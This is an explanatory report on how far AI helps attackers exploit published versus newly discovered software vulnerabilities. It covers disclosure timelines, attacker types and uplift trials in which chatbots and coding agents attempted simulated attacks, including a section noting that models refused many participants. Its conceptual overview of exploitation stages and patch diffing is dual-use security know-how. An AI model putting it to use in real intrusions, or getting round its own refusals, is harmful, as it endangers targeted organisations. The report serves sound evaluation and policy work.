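# Known and Novel Vulnerabilities as Tasks in Trials of AI Uplift to Hackers

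## What is the difference between exploiting a known vulnerability and discovering a new one?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. An exploit is code, or a specially made input, that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as the ability to run commands on another person's machine. Hackers can exploit a published flaw in systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix, or they can find and exploit a flaw that nobody has reported.

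To measure how much artificial intelligence helps hackers, researchers give some people an AI system, withhold it from others and compare the results. They can build the tasks from published flaws or unreported ones. The two kinds of task test help with different work, and there is no particular reason to expect the same result from both.

### The life of one flaw

Larkview is a fictional library that thousands of websites use to open uploaded photographs. In May 2019 one of its programmers adds support for an old image format and forgets to check the size stated in each file. A file with a false size makes Larkview write past the end of the memory it has reserved. Nobody notices until February 2026, when a security researcher reading the code spots the missing check and writes to the maintainers, who confirm the problem. On 2 March they add a fix to the project's public code repository.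 On 16 March they release a new version with an advisory and a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies the flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A hotel chain updates its booking site two days later, but a county hospital doesn't install the new version until September.

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists the usual stages as discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign the vulnerability's CVE number, ideally as part of the first public disclosure.

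Until the researcher's letter arrives, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the maintainers do not know about it and no patch exists. An attacker must find it before using it, with no clue which line of the library is wrong. Larkview's flaw stays in the library for almost seven years, which is not unusual. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 and put their average life at 6.9 years, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

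People disagree about what to call a flaw that has been reported to the software's maintainers but not yet patched. Red Hat, the Linux company, warns that "zero-day" has no strict definition, with some people using it for a flaw without a patch and others for a flaw that nobody has published. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, uses the phrase "previously unknown" in its entry for *zero day attack* but doesn't specify to whom. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term narrowly, for flaws unknown to the maintainers. The wording matters little to an outside attacker, who still has to find the flaw unaided because nothing about it is public yet.

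From 2 March the flaw is an N-day (some papers write "one-day"), meaning it is public, usually has a patch, and is still open on systems without the patch. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given system. It is sixteen days for the hotel and about six months for the hospital, so an attacker can still use the flaw on one system after it has been fixed on another. For the first fourteen days, anybody can read the fix in the repository while ordinary users wait for the release. Xiao and colleagues found a median wait of 19 days for 18 patches to the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and Firefox is relatively quick. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch-to-PoC* that Linux kernel fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions people run, and a few take more than half a year.

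Publishing a vulnerability can attract many attackers. An older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, described in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), examined 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

The history of a real vulnerability is seldom as clear as Larkview's. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure of 98% of them but found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%, and they could not find the date on which somebody told the vendor for any of them. Many of the exploitation dates were actually the day a catalogue listed the flaw. So a researcher who picks a past vulnerability for a trial often cannot tell from public records whether its first attackers used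 it as a zero-day. The researcher can, however, control how much the participants know about it.

### Four jobs

An attack on Larkview involves four separate jobs. Finding the flaw means noticing that the size check is missing. Triggering it means making a file that sets it off, which typically crashes the program. This file, called a proof of concept, shows that the flaw is real. Building the exploit means turning the crash into control over the machine. Finally, running the operation means choosing victims, getting the file onto their servers and avoiding detection for long enough to steal or break something.

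Outsiders most easily confuse triggering a vulnerability with exploiting it. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test of AI models on flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, calls these "fundamentally different tasks". A crash shows only that the program misbehaves, while an exploit has to make it misbehave in a way the attacker chooses, usually despite defences built to prevent this. Some crashes cannot be turned into exploits. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, and asked AI agents (models that run tools and commands by themselves) to build working exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the team's estimate that an attacker can get as far as running code with only 60 to 70% of these vulnerabilities, even with the standard defences switched off.

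Researchers score the two tasks differently. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, a proof of concept counted if it crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file the program was not permitted to access, again only on the unpatched version. Neither score covers finding targets, delivering the exploit or escaping detection, which Xiao and colleagues point out all take time and resources. A trial that stops at a working exploit therefore measures only part of an attack.

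### Degrees of "known"

Publishing a flaw spares the attacker some of these jobs. How many depends on what exactly is public.

| What is public | What the attacker has | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a zero-day) | The software itself | Find, trigger, exploit, operate |
| A bare CVE entry | The product and usually the kind of flaw | Locate it precisely, trigger, exploit, operate |
| A patch | The changed code | Work out what the change prevents, trigger, exploit, operate |
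| A proof of concept | An input that sets off the flaw | Exploit, operate |
| A ready-made exploit | Code that already gains control | Adapt it to the target, operate |

A patch is meant to protect people, but it can also help an attacker, who can compare the old version of a program with the new one. This is called patch diffing. Suppose Larkview's new release differs from the old in two hundred lines, and one of them checks the declared size of an image. A competent reader infers that the old version accepted files that declared a false size, and can now study one function instead of searching the whole library. The reader must still work out how to reach that function and what input to give it. The comparison is harder with closed-source software, because the vendor publishes only compiled programs, without the names and structure that help a human follow the code. This work used to be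 slow and specialised. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. A patch can still be enough to start from. Pu and colleagues built an AI system to reproduce Linux flaws, and its only outside input is the identifier of a fix.

CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities, includes a rough equivalent of this ladder, which measures how far exploitation has come. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* sets out the levels. In earlier versions of CVSS, these ran from "unproven" through "proof of concept" and "functional" to "high". The newest version has only "unreported", "proof of concept" and "attacked". "Unreported" describes a public flaw for which nobody has reported an exploit or an attack, not a zero-day, though trial designers could easily confuse the two.

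Most published vulnerabilities have no public exploit code. Householder and colleagues, whose figures Bonhomme and Dulaunoy quote, found such code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVE entries, or about 4%.

The levels of help also overlap. Developers often add a test along with a fix to make sure the bug does not come back, and that test can be close to a proof of concept. Wang and colleagues recovered triggering inputs for browser flaws from such tests, while Xiao and colleagues removed the tests before giving the patches to their models. Two teams could therefore each say they gave a model "the patch" but have given it quite different amounts of help. *ExploitGym* lets a researcher supply or withhold the description, the trigger and the patch separately, and it withholds the patch by default.

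### What an uplift trial measures

Uplift is the difference in performance between people with AI access and comparable people without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who run studies of this kind, most of them randomised trials. The researchers assign participants by chance either to a group with AI or to a control group without it, set both the same tasks, and decide beforehand what counts as success. Chance matters here. If participants chose for themselves, the AI group might fill up with people who were already better with computers, and their skill would pass for the AI's contribution. With *p* as the share of a group that succeeds, the result is a subtraction:

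$$\text{uplift} = p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{control}}$$

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial for the UK's AI Security Institute that divided 157 participants equally between AI and control conditions. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, the uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people, but the estimates for completing whole attacks were generally too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

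The control group's success rate depends on how much is publicly known about the vulnerability. If a web search turns up a working exploit for Larkview and the rules allow searching, control participants will download it and succeed, and uplift will be close to zero however capable the AI is. If both groups get only the CVE entry, the control group's success rate drops, which leaves room for a difference to appear. If the flaw is unreported, the control group's success rate may be close to zero. If the AI group's rate is too, uplift will again be close to zero, this time because almost everyone fails.

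Developers and testers often publish the share of tasks that a model solves alone, which is not a measure of uplift. That share includes tasks that people would have managed without AI, because there is no control group to subtract. It also cannot stand in for the success rate of people with AI, because a person may ask the wrong question, distrust a right answer or give up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial outside hacking, for example, followed 153 novices through laboratory work of a kind on which AI models score well in written tests. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance.

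Agents may narrow this gap. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the tasks from the RAND trial, with plain instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. The agent solved every task in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed with 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work. The agent also ran on newer models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using an agent. But if a person only needs to pass the task along, the success rate of people with AI should approach the agent's own. Measuring uplift would still require subtracting the control group's success rate.

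### Two rival hypotheses

One view is that AI helps most with published flaws, because finding the flaw is the hard part and the description already identifies it. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known evidence for this view, from an early experiment. The researchers gave an agent running GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 15 real vulnerabilities, mostly in web applications. The agent exploited 87% of them in at least one of five attempts when it had the CVE description, but only 7% without it. The researchers concluded that it was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

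I would put less weight on that contrast than it usually gets.

Without the description, the agent identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one of those five, so the description evidently helped with more than locating the flaw. The larger difficulty is that this result measures the agent working alone, whereas in a trial the control group reads the description too. The hypothesis holds for uplift only if the work that remains after reading is hard for people and easier for AI. Xiao and colleagues give some reason to believe this. They report that building the exploit has historically depended on scarce reverse-engineering skill more than any other step in an N-day attack, and that current models have largely removed that obstacle.

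The rival view is that AI helps most with discovery, because people lack the time to search large amounts of code. *The zero-days are numbered*, from Firefox's maker Mozilla, says the best human researchers find bugs by reasoning through source code, a slow process that few people can do, and judges that an AI model now does it equally well. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), veteran security researcher Thomas Ptacek argues that much ordinary software has been safe because of a "scarcity of elite attention", meaning that no one skilled enough had examined it. An AI agent can go through every file without getting bored. Mozilla's judgement rests on its own code, and Ptacek's essay is a forecast; neither compares people with and without AI. Ptacek also reports that a colleague doubts exploits will come as easily as discoveries, because modern systems have layers of defence. If the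 colleague is right, AI could produce a large uplift in finding flaws and a much smaller one in completed attacks.

Each hypothesis could be true of a different group. A novice with a CVE entry lacks the skill to build the exploit, while an expert has the skill but not the months needed to read a million lines of code. If a trial pooled novices and experts, the average uplift might be the same on both kinds of task, even if uplift within each group differed greatly from one kind to the other.

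## Which attackers use known vulnerabilities, and which use new ones?

Criminals mostly break in with published flaws, stolen passwords and deception. State-backed groups and the spyware companies that supply governments account for most of the zero-days that investigators can attribute. But a few extortion gangs use zero-days repeatedly, and one of the most successful state campaigns of recent years relied on flaws that were already public.

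### How intrusions begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors such as forensics firms, police forces and insurers. Excluding accidents and misuse by insiders, attackers began 31% of these breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. They began 13% with stolen passwords or other credentials, down from 22%. Part of that fall is due to Verizon now counting "pretexting", in which an attacker talks an employee into granting access, as a separate category. Without that change, the figure for credentials would have been 16%.

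Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, got nearly the same result from its own investigations in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 32% of intrusions began with an exploit and 11% with phishing by telephone, the second most common route. The 32% figure doesn't separate published flaws from zero-days, the distinction a trial designer would most want.

Both datasets also include only intrusions that somebody noticed, and criminals are easier to notice than spies. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the attackers themselves told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of ransomware cases, as extortion requires. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Google links to Chinese espionage, lasted 393 days on average. Verizon found state-affiliated attackers in close to 15% of breaches, but the true share could well be higher because undetected intrusions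 aren't counted. Both datasets also end before the strongest current AI models appeared.

### Getting in without a vulnerability

More than two-thirds of the breaches in Verizon's count began without an exploit. Stolen passwords were the first step in 13% of breaches, but attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39%, often after getting in another way. Verizon also compared ransomware victims with records of leaked passwords. Among victims with a leak during the year, half had one in the 95 days before the gang publicly named them.

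A criminal can also pay someone else to break in. Initial access brokers break into organisations and sell the access, typically for about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. Mandiant found that 30% of ransomware operations began with access from another group's earlier intrusion, twice the share in 2024. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's arrival fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. A ransomware gang may therefore never use an exploit itself, even when its supplier used one.

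Spies also use these routes. About a quarter of the espionage-motivated incidents in Verizon's data involved social engineering, such as approaching a target's employees with false job offers. Mandiant reports that some intruders who stay in a network for more than a year prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware.

Attackers also ask AI for help with a variety of techniques. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into systems, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Across all stages of an attack, less than 2.5% of the help they sought was for rare techniques, defined as those already used by at most one known piece of malware. The study covers only users whom one company caught, so it probably leaves out skilled and careful attackers.

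### How many flaws attackers use, and how soon

Attackers exploit very few of the vulnerabilities that are made public. They had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 published in 2025, or about 1%, by the end of that year, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (2026). The count comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks evidence of exploitation from hundreds of sources.

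A shortage of public code does not explain this. In *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, Condon (2026) counts over 14,000 exploits for more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. That would be roughly a quarter of the year's entries, far above the 4% in the older count by Householder and colleagues. However, much of the new code is AI-generated, and a good deal of that doesn't work or is fake.

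The 1% will grow, because attackers had only days to exploit a flaw published in December. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a different measure, which was 1.4% for the first half of 2026. It divides the 495 flaws of any age for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in those months by all the vulnerabilities published in the same months. Neither the 1% nor the 1.4% is the chance that a given flaw will ever be exploited. The 1.4% is down from 2.7% in late 2023 because the number of published flaws has grown faster than the number of newly exploited ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose 45% on the previous six months, and the number of newly exploited ones rose 10%.

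The two main sources seem to contradict each other on how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Garrity finds a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Kutscher finds that exploitation in 2025 came a mean of seven days before the patch.

The clocks start at different events and the two firms track different sets of flaws, but much of the gap could come from the choice of average. Suppose attackers start exploiting nine flaws ten days after the patch, and had been exploiting a tenth for 200 days before its patch:

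$$\text{mean} = \frac{9 \times 10 - 200}{10} = -11 \text{ days}, \qquad \text{median} = +10 \text{ days}$$

A single long-running zero-day has pulled the mean time from patch to exploitation below zero, although attackers waited for the patch in nine cases out of ten. Kutscher concludes from the negative mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". VulnCheck's figures suggest that this happens with a sizeable minority of flaws. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 28.96% of newly exploited flaws in 2025 showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, as did 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Garrity adds that some of these are not zero-days, since an attacker can exploit a flaw on publication day when a patch is already available. However, the figures also miss early attacks that are never discovered.

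All of these statistics count each flaw once, however many victims are attacked through it. If an intelligence service used ten zero-days against one ministry each, and a gang used one old flaw against 500 companies, ten of the eleven flaws would be zero-days, but 500 of the 510 victims would have been attacked through a published one. Verizon's data on daily activity give some idea of how much old flaws matter. Verizon looked at 991 vulnerabilities from the exploited-flaw catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, all with attacks detected in the past year. Nearly half were attacked almost every day, and 80% of those dated from before 2024. Most of this traffic is probably automated, and it shows attempts rather than successful break-ins.

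### Who uses the zero-days

Google's threat intelligence team publishes the best-known count of zero-days by type of attacker. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It defines a zero-day as a flaw exploited before a patch was public, so the count can include flaws the maintainers knew about but had not yet fixed.

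Google could link 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted as exploited in 2025 to a type of attacker. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google attributed 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, 15 to state espionage groups and 9 to financially motivated groups. These totals include probable attributions. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) puts the firm attributions at 15 for the vendors and 12 for states. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to the vendors than to states' own espionage groups. But a Google engineer told The Record that most of these vendors "primarily sell to nation-states". Governments and their suppliers together account for 33 of the 42.

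That leaves 48 zero-days with no known user. Criminals account for 9 of the 42 attributed cases, or 21%. Their share of all 90 would be 10% if they were behind none of the other 48, and 63% if they were behind all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the count cannot narrow the range. The yearly numbers are also small, so they can vary a lot from year to year. Google attributed ten zero-days to financially motivated groups in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025. The number attributed to North Korean state groups fell from five to none in a single year.

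Attackers differ in the kinds of flaws they use. Spyware vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, where a single attack can need a chain of three or more vulnerabilities, each counted separately. State groups favour "edge devices" such as firewalls and VPN appliances, which sit between an organisation and the internet and seldom run monitoring software. Some zero-days in this equipment are quite simple. Charrier and colleagues describe common flaws that let an attacker enter commands through an input field, without the difficult memory manipulation that a browser exploit usually needs. A zero-day task in a trial could therefore be easier than an N-day task.

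### Why criminals reuse exploits

Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams explain much of this pattern in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*. Security advice often assumes that attackers will try every hole they can find. The three economists and computer scientists assume instead that building an exploit has a large fixed cost, so an attacker with one that still works will put off building another. Their model follows this choice over time, but a single-period version shows the idea. The attacker builds a new exploit only if

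$$v \, N \, (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) > C$$

where *N* is the number of systems within reach, *s* is the share that each exploit can still break into, *v* is the average profit per system and *C* is the cost of the new exploit.

Suppose a gang can reach 10,000 websites that use Larkview, the fictional image library, and earns $20 from each one it breaks into. Its exploit for an older Larkview flaw still works on 30% of them. An exploit for the new flaw would work on 50% but cost $60,000 to build. Switching would bring in only $40,000 more, so the gang keeps using the old exploit. Once enough owners have patched the older flaw that the old exploit works on only 10% of the sites, switching would bring in $80,000 more, so the gang builds the new one.

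The full model predicts that mass attackers will tend to use one vulnerability per version of a program, choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to start using new ones. Allodi, Massacci and Williams found all three patterns in a large set of recorded attacks. Those records predate today's AI, and the model covers attackers who want many victims and don't care who they are, so it is of little use for predicting how a spy would target a particular ministry.

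Slow patching keeps *s*<sub>old</sub> high. Organisations in Verizon's data had completely fixed only 26% of the CISA-listed flaws found on their systems, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Brokers were still offering access through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail server, mostly two to three years after disclosure.

AI mainly affects *C*. If models can build N-day exploits quickly and cheaply, the inequality implies that criminals should move to new flaws sooner and use more of them. Verizon's analysts similarly warn that automation could change the pattern they found, in which attackers tend to return to recently exploited flaws. The drop in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days fits this prediction, but defenders getting better at spotting attacks could also explain it. And the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was about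 200 in the first half of 2026, barely changed from 194 and 196 in the VulnCheck figures for 2025 and 2024.

### What a secret flaw is worth

Zero-days are bought and sold, mostly in private. In April 2024 TechCrunch reported that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, was offering $5 million to $7 million for zero-days that break into iPhones. Phone exploits are among the most expensive, and a zero-day in an ordinary program can cost far less. The Hacker News reported in August 2025 that a seller on a Russian-language forum had advertised one for WinRAR, a file-compression program, at $80,000. Both figures are advertised prices, not records of sales.

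A successful gang could afford the exploit, since the median ransom payment in Verizon's data was $139,875 and one payment might cover it. But a $700 password can lead to the same ransom, and 69% of victims don't pay. The zero-day makes sense for a criminal who can use it on hundreds of organisations before a patch arrives. Getting caught afterwards does the gang relatively little harm, because by then it has the data it means to sell back.

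A state usually wants to read the mail of a few particular targets for years. Each use of a zero-day risks exposing the flaw, and once the vendor issues a patch, the flaw stops working on any target that installs the patch. So the state spends money on secrecy and has reason to use the flaw sparingly. The long lives that RAND found for zero-days suggest that a state can benefit from this spending for years. Some targets also patch promptly, which leaves few published flaws for an attacker set on reaching them.

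States can find zero-days, buy them, or steal the material needed to find more. In the BRICKSTORM campaign, according to Charrier and colleagues, the intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code that could reveal new flaws in products used by thousands of customers. In a state-backed theft listed in Verizon's chronology of the year, intruders took source code from F5, a maker of network equipment, along with information on vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet disclosed.

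### Criminals with zero-days, states with old flaws

The clearest criminal exception is FIN11, the group behind most extortion under the Cl0p name. Google has seen it or associated groups exploit zero-days in four of the last five years. In 2025, attackers claiming the Cl0p name broke into companies through Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large firms use for finance and administration. They were exploiting the software by 9 August, weeks before a patch existed, and wrote to executives at numerous companies in late September saying they had the data. This closely fits the business case for criminals to use a zero-day, which is that they can breach many victims before the attack is exposed.

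A second case suggests that the habit may be spreading. In July 2025 a group that overlaps with Evil Corp, a long-established Russian criminal organisation, used a WinRAR zero-day to deliver malware. Google had not seen this group use a zero-day to gain access before. Other attackers used the same flaw around that time, including a group suspected of being related to RomCom, which carries out both crime and espionage.

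Ransomware gangs may exploit a flaw only after others have used it as a zero-day, so the share of ransomware-linked flaws that began as zero-days can overstate how much the gangs depend on them. Condon reports that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware came to light because somebody had exploited them as zero-days, which suggests much more dependence than these cases do. But only a small number of new flaws were linked to ransomware, and the first attacker need not have been a ransomware gang. For example, four flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint began as zero-days, and VulnCheck eventually connected them with 29 threat groups and 18 kinds of ransomware, with some double counting. A gang that started exploiting one of them after the patch was attacking an N-day, yet the flaw still counts towards the 56.4%. Condon also found that a third of the ransomware-linked flaws had no public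 or commercial exploit by January 2026, so at least some of these attackers had code that an ordinary participant in a trial could not have downloaded.

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The criminals planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them. The case is good evidence that criminals are trying to develop zero-day exploits with AI. It can't be used to measure uplift, because nobody knows whether the same people could have built the exploit without AI, or how many others have tried and failed.

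State attackers often don't use zero-days. In August 2025 the US National Security Agency and agencies from a dozen other countries described a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against telecommunications and other networks around the world, which overlaps with the group known as Salt Typhoon. They said the attackers had considerable success with publicly known vulnerabilities, including a Cisco flaw from 2018, and that they had seen no zero-day exploitation in the campaign. Charrier and colleagues report that more Chinese groups are also exploiting flaws close to the date of disclosure, and that the time before several groups are using a newly published flaw is shrinking. Well-funded attackers are therefore also investing in exploiting N-days quickly.

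A sophisticated actor is one with the staff, money and time to find its own vulnerabilities, but it will still use a known one if the target hasn't patched it. No public dataset gives the share of each actor's break-ins that used a zero-day, so anyone who weights a trial's results by type of attacker has to estimate that share.

| Type of attacker | Usual ways in | Use of zero-days | Main uncertainty |
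|---|---|---|---|
| Mass criminals, including botnet operators | Old, easily exploited flaws; stolen passwords | Apparently rare | Attack traffic shows attempts and often not who made them |
| Access brokers and most ransomware gangs | Stolen or purchased access, deception, N-days | Occasional; many join after disclosure | Breach data do not separate N-days from zero-days |
| Leading extortion groups, such as FIN11 | Flaws in widely used business software | Repeated | Well documented, but for very few groups |
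| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | Chains of flaws in phones and browsers | Heavy: 18 of the 42 attributed in 2025 | 48 further zero-days have no known user |
| State espionage groups | N-days and zero-days in edge devices; passwords; social engineering | Substantial: 15 of the 42 attributed in 2025 | Quiet operations surface late or never, so the balance between old and new flaws is unknown |

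## What have trials with human participants found?

In controlled studies, chatbots from 2025 and earlier helped beginners somewhat, mostly with getting started and understanding code. Researchers detected little benefit for more skilled people. These studies predate the agents that can now carry out a whole attack by themselves, and they don't show whether AI helps people more with published flaws or unreported ones.

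### The RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran RAND's trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026 to study attackers below expert level. The 157 participants were either novices or technical participants, and some of the technical group had a background in cybersecurity. The trial used three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a simulated attack from beginning to end, and participants had eight hours to work. Those with AI used leading models of the time as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

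Nearly everyone failed to complete the two harder chains, with or without AI. The remaining result is the 18-point gain for novices on the easiest chain. RAND's summary doesn't include the two rates behind that difference, so it could be a rise from 10% to 28% or from 60% to 78%. If half of the participants were novices, each group had only about 39 of them, and chance alone could produce a gap that large.

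The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In its summary, RAND does not match these topics to individual chains or report separate results for published and undiscovered flaws. Readers therefore can't tell whether people failed to complete the harder chains because they had to find a flaw themselves or for some other reason, such as the number of steps.

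### Getting started, and getting further

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

Help at the start can matter a good deal. Take a three-step chain in which 40% of unaided novices pass the first step, and half of those who reach each later step pass it. If AI doubles the pass rate at the first step and does nothing afterwards, the share who complete the chain doubles too:

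$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.10 \qquad 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.20$$

The uplift over the whole chain is 10 percentage points, although the AI was no use for two of the three steps.

Weak uplift at the later questions doesn't prove that AI was useless there, however. AI probably helped some weaker participants pass the opening questions when they would otherwise have dropped out, and their later failures then counted against the AI group. Equal pass rates at the later questions could hide real help, because the AI group would contain more weak participants than the control group. The order of the steps also matters, because if a chain opens with a hidden flaw that almost nobody finds, the trial collects almost no data on whether AI helps people exploit it.

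Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures exclude participants who never finished.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those people (about 16, or a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and an attacker whose model never refuses might gain more.

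### The same tasks, given to an agent

Anthropic's Claude Code, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, later solved all of RAND's challenges. It took less than an hour on each and, Sperisen and colleagues report, cost less than $20 in total. The researchers supervised only lightly, stepping in when a process hung. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on progress a different model had already made on the target, so not all the times and costs are for attacks started from scratch.

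Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. They infer this from how simple their instructions were, and describe no novices using the agent. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Novices used to need ready-made code from a better programmer to exploit even a published flaw, but an agent can write that code on demand. This argument covers published flaws but not unreported ones.

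The challenges were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Nobody was defending the systems, and Sperisen and colleagues suggest that tests of this kind may soon be too easy to distinguish between strong models. AISI has since built a harder test, a hardened imitation of a company network with no planted attack path. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models working alone compromised it. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A network with no planted path can still have published flaws, weak settings or reused passwords, so this result does not by itself show that the models found new vulnerabilities.

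### From an agent's success to a person's

An agent that succeeds alone helps a person only if the person gets it running and lets it work. Let *a* be the agent's success rate and *d* the share of people with access who hand the task over in this way. If everyone else with access does no better than the control group, then

$$p_{\text{AI}} = d\,a + (1-d)\,p_{\text{control}}$$

and subtracting the control group's rate gives

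$$\text{uplift} = d\,(a - p_{\text{control}})$$

Almost no one without AI succeeded on RAND's harder chains, while the agent solved them all. Uplift on these chains would be close to *d*, the share of novices who hand the task over to the agent. If half of them did, about half would succeed, an uplift of roughly 50 percentage points. On an easier chain that 40% of people could complete unaided, the same *d* would give an uplift of 30 points.

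In the 2025 trial, chatbots produced a sizeable gain only on the easiest chain, because both groups failed the harder ones. Agents would probably reverse this pattern, with the largest gains on tasks that the agent can do and people cannot.

The original control group is a reasonable comparison for this rough estimate, because the tasks were the same and people without AI are unlikely to have improved much within months. But nobody measured *d*, and it can't be worked out from the control group. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users may find an agent daunting to install, though they expect this barrier to fall, partly because chatbots can explain the steps. A beginner might also fail to notice a hung process that a researcher would restart. Skilled people could do better than the formula predicts, since they can suggest an approach when the agent gets stuck. Measuring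 all this would take a new randomised trial. It would have to be quick, since RAND dates the agents' capabilities to April 2026, a month before it published the trial of the chatbots.

*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standard task libraries and versioned infrastructure for running evaluations among the remedies that practitioners are developing. With these, researchers could repeat a human trial on newer models without rebuilding it, much as RAND reused its challenges for the agent.

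### Reading unfamiliar programs

Attackers need reverse engineering to understand patches for closed-source software and to look for unreported flaws in it. Reverse engineering is the skill of working out what a compiled program does without its source code.

In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues tested how AI affects people's ability to find flaws in a program by reading its code. The team, from Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the French institute EURECOM, ran the experiment in 2024 and 2025 with 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. The researchers wrote two programs of 26 functions each and planted flaws in both. Each participant worked on both programs but had AI for only one, chosen at random. The AI was GPT-4o or another model of that period, built into a standard analysis tool. Participants could read the code but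 not run it, and had to explain in writing how someone could get a secret out of the program. Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8.

Novices' scores per minute of work rose from 0.04 without AI to 0.07 with it, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded scores. Experts showed no significant change. The measure combines understanding with speed, so the novices may have understood more or finished sooner. The novices reported an average of two years of reverse-engineering experience, compared with six for the experts, so they may have had more in common with RAND's technical participants than with its novices.

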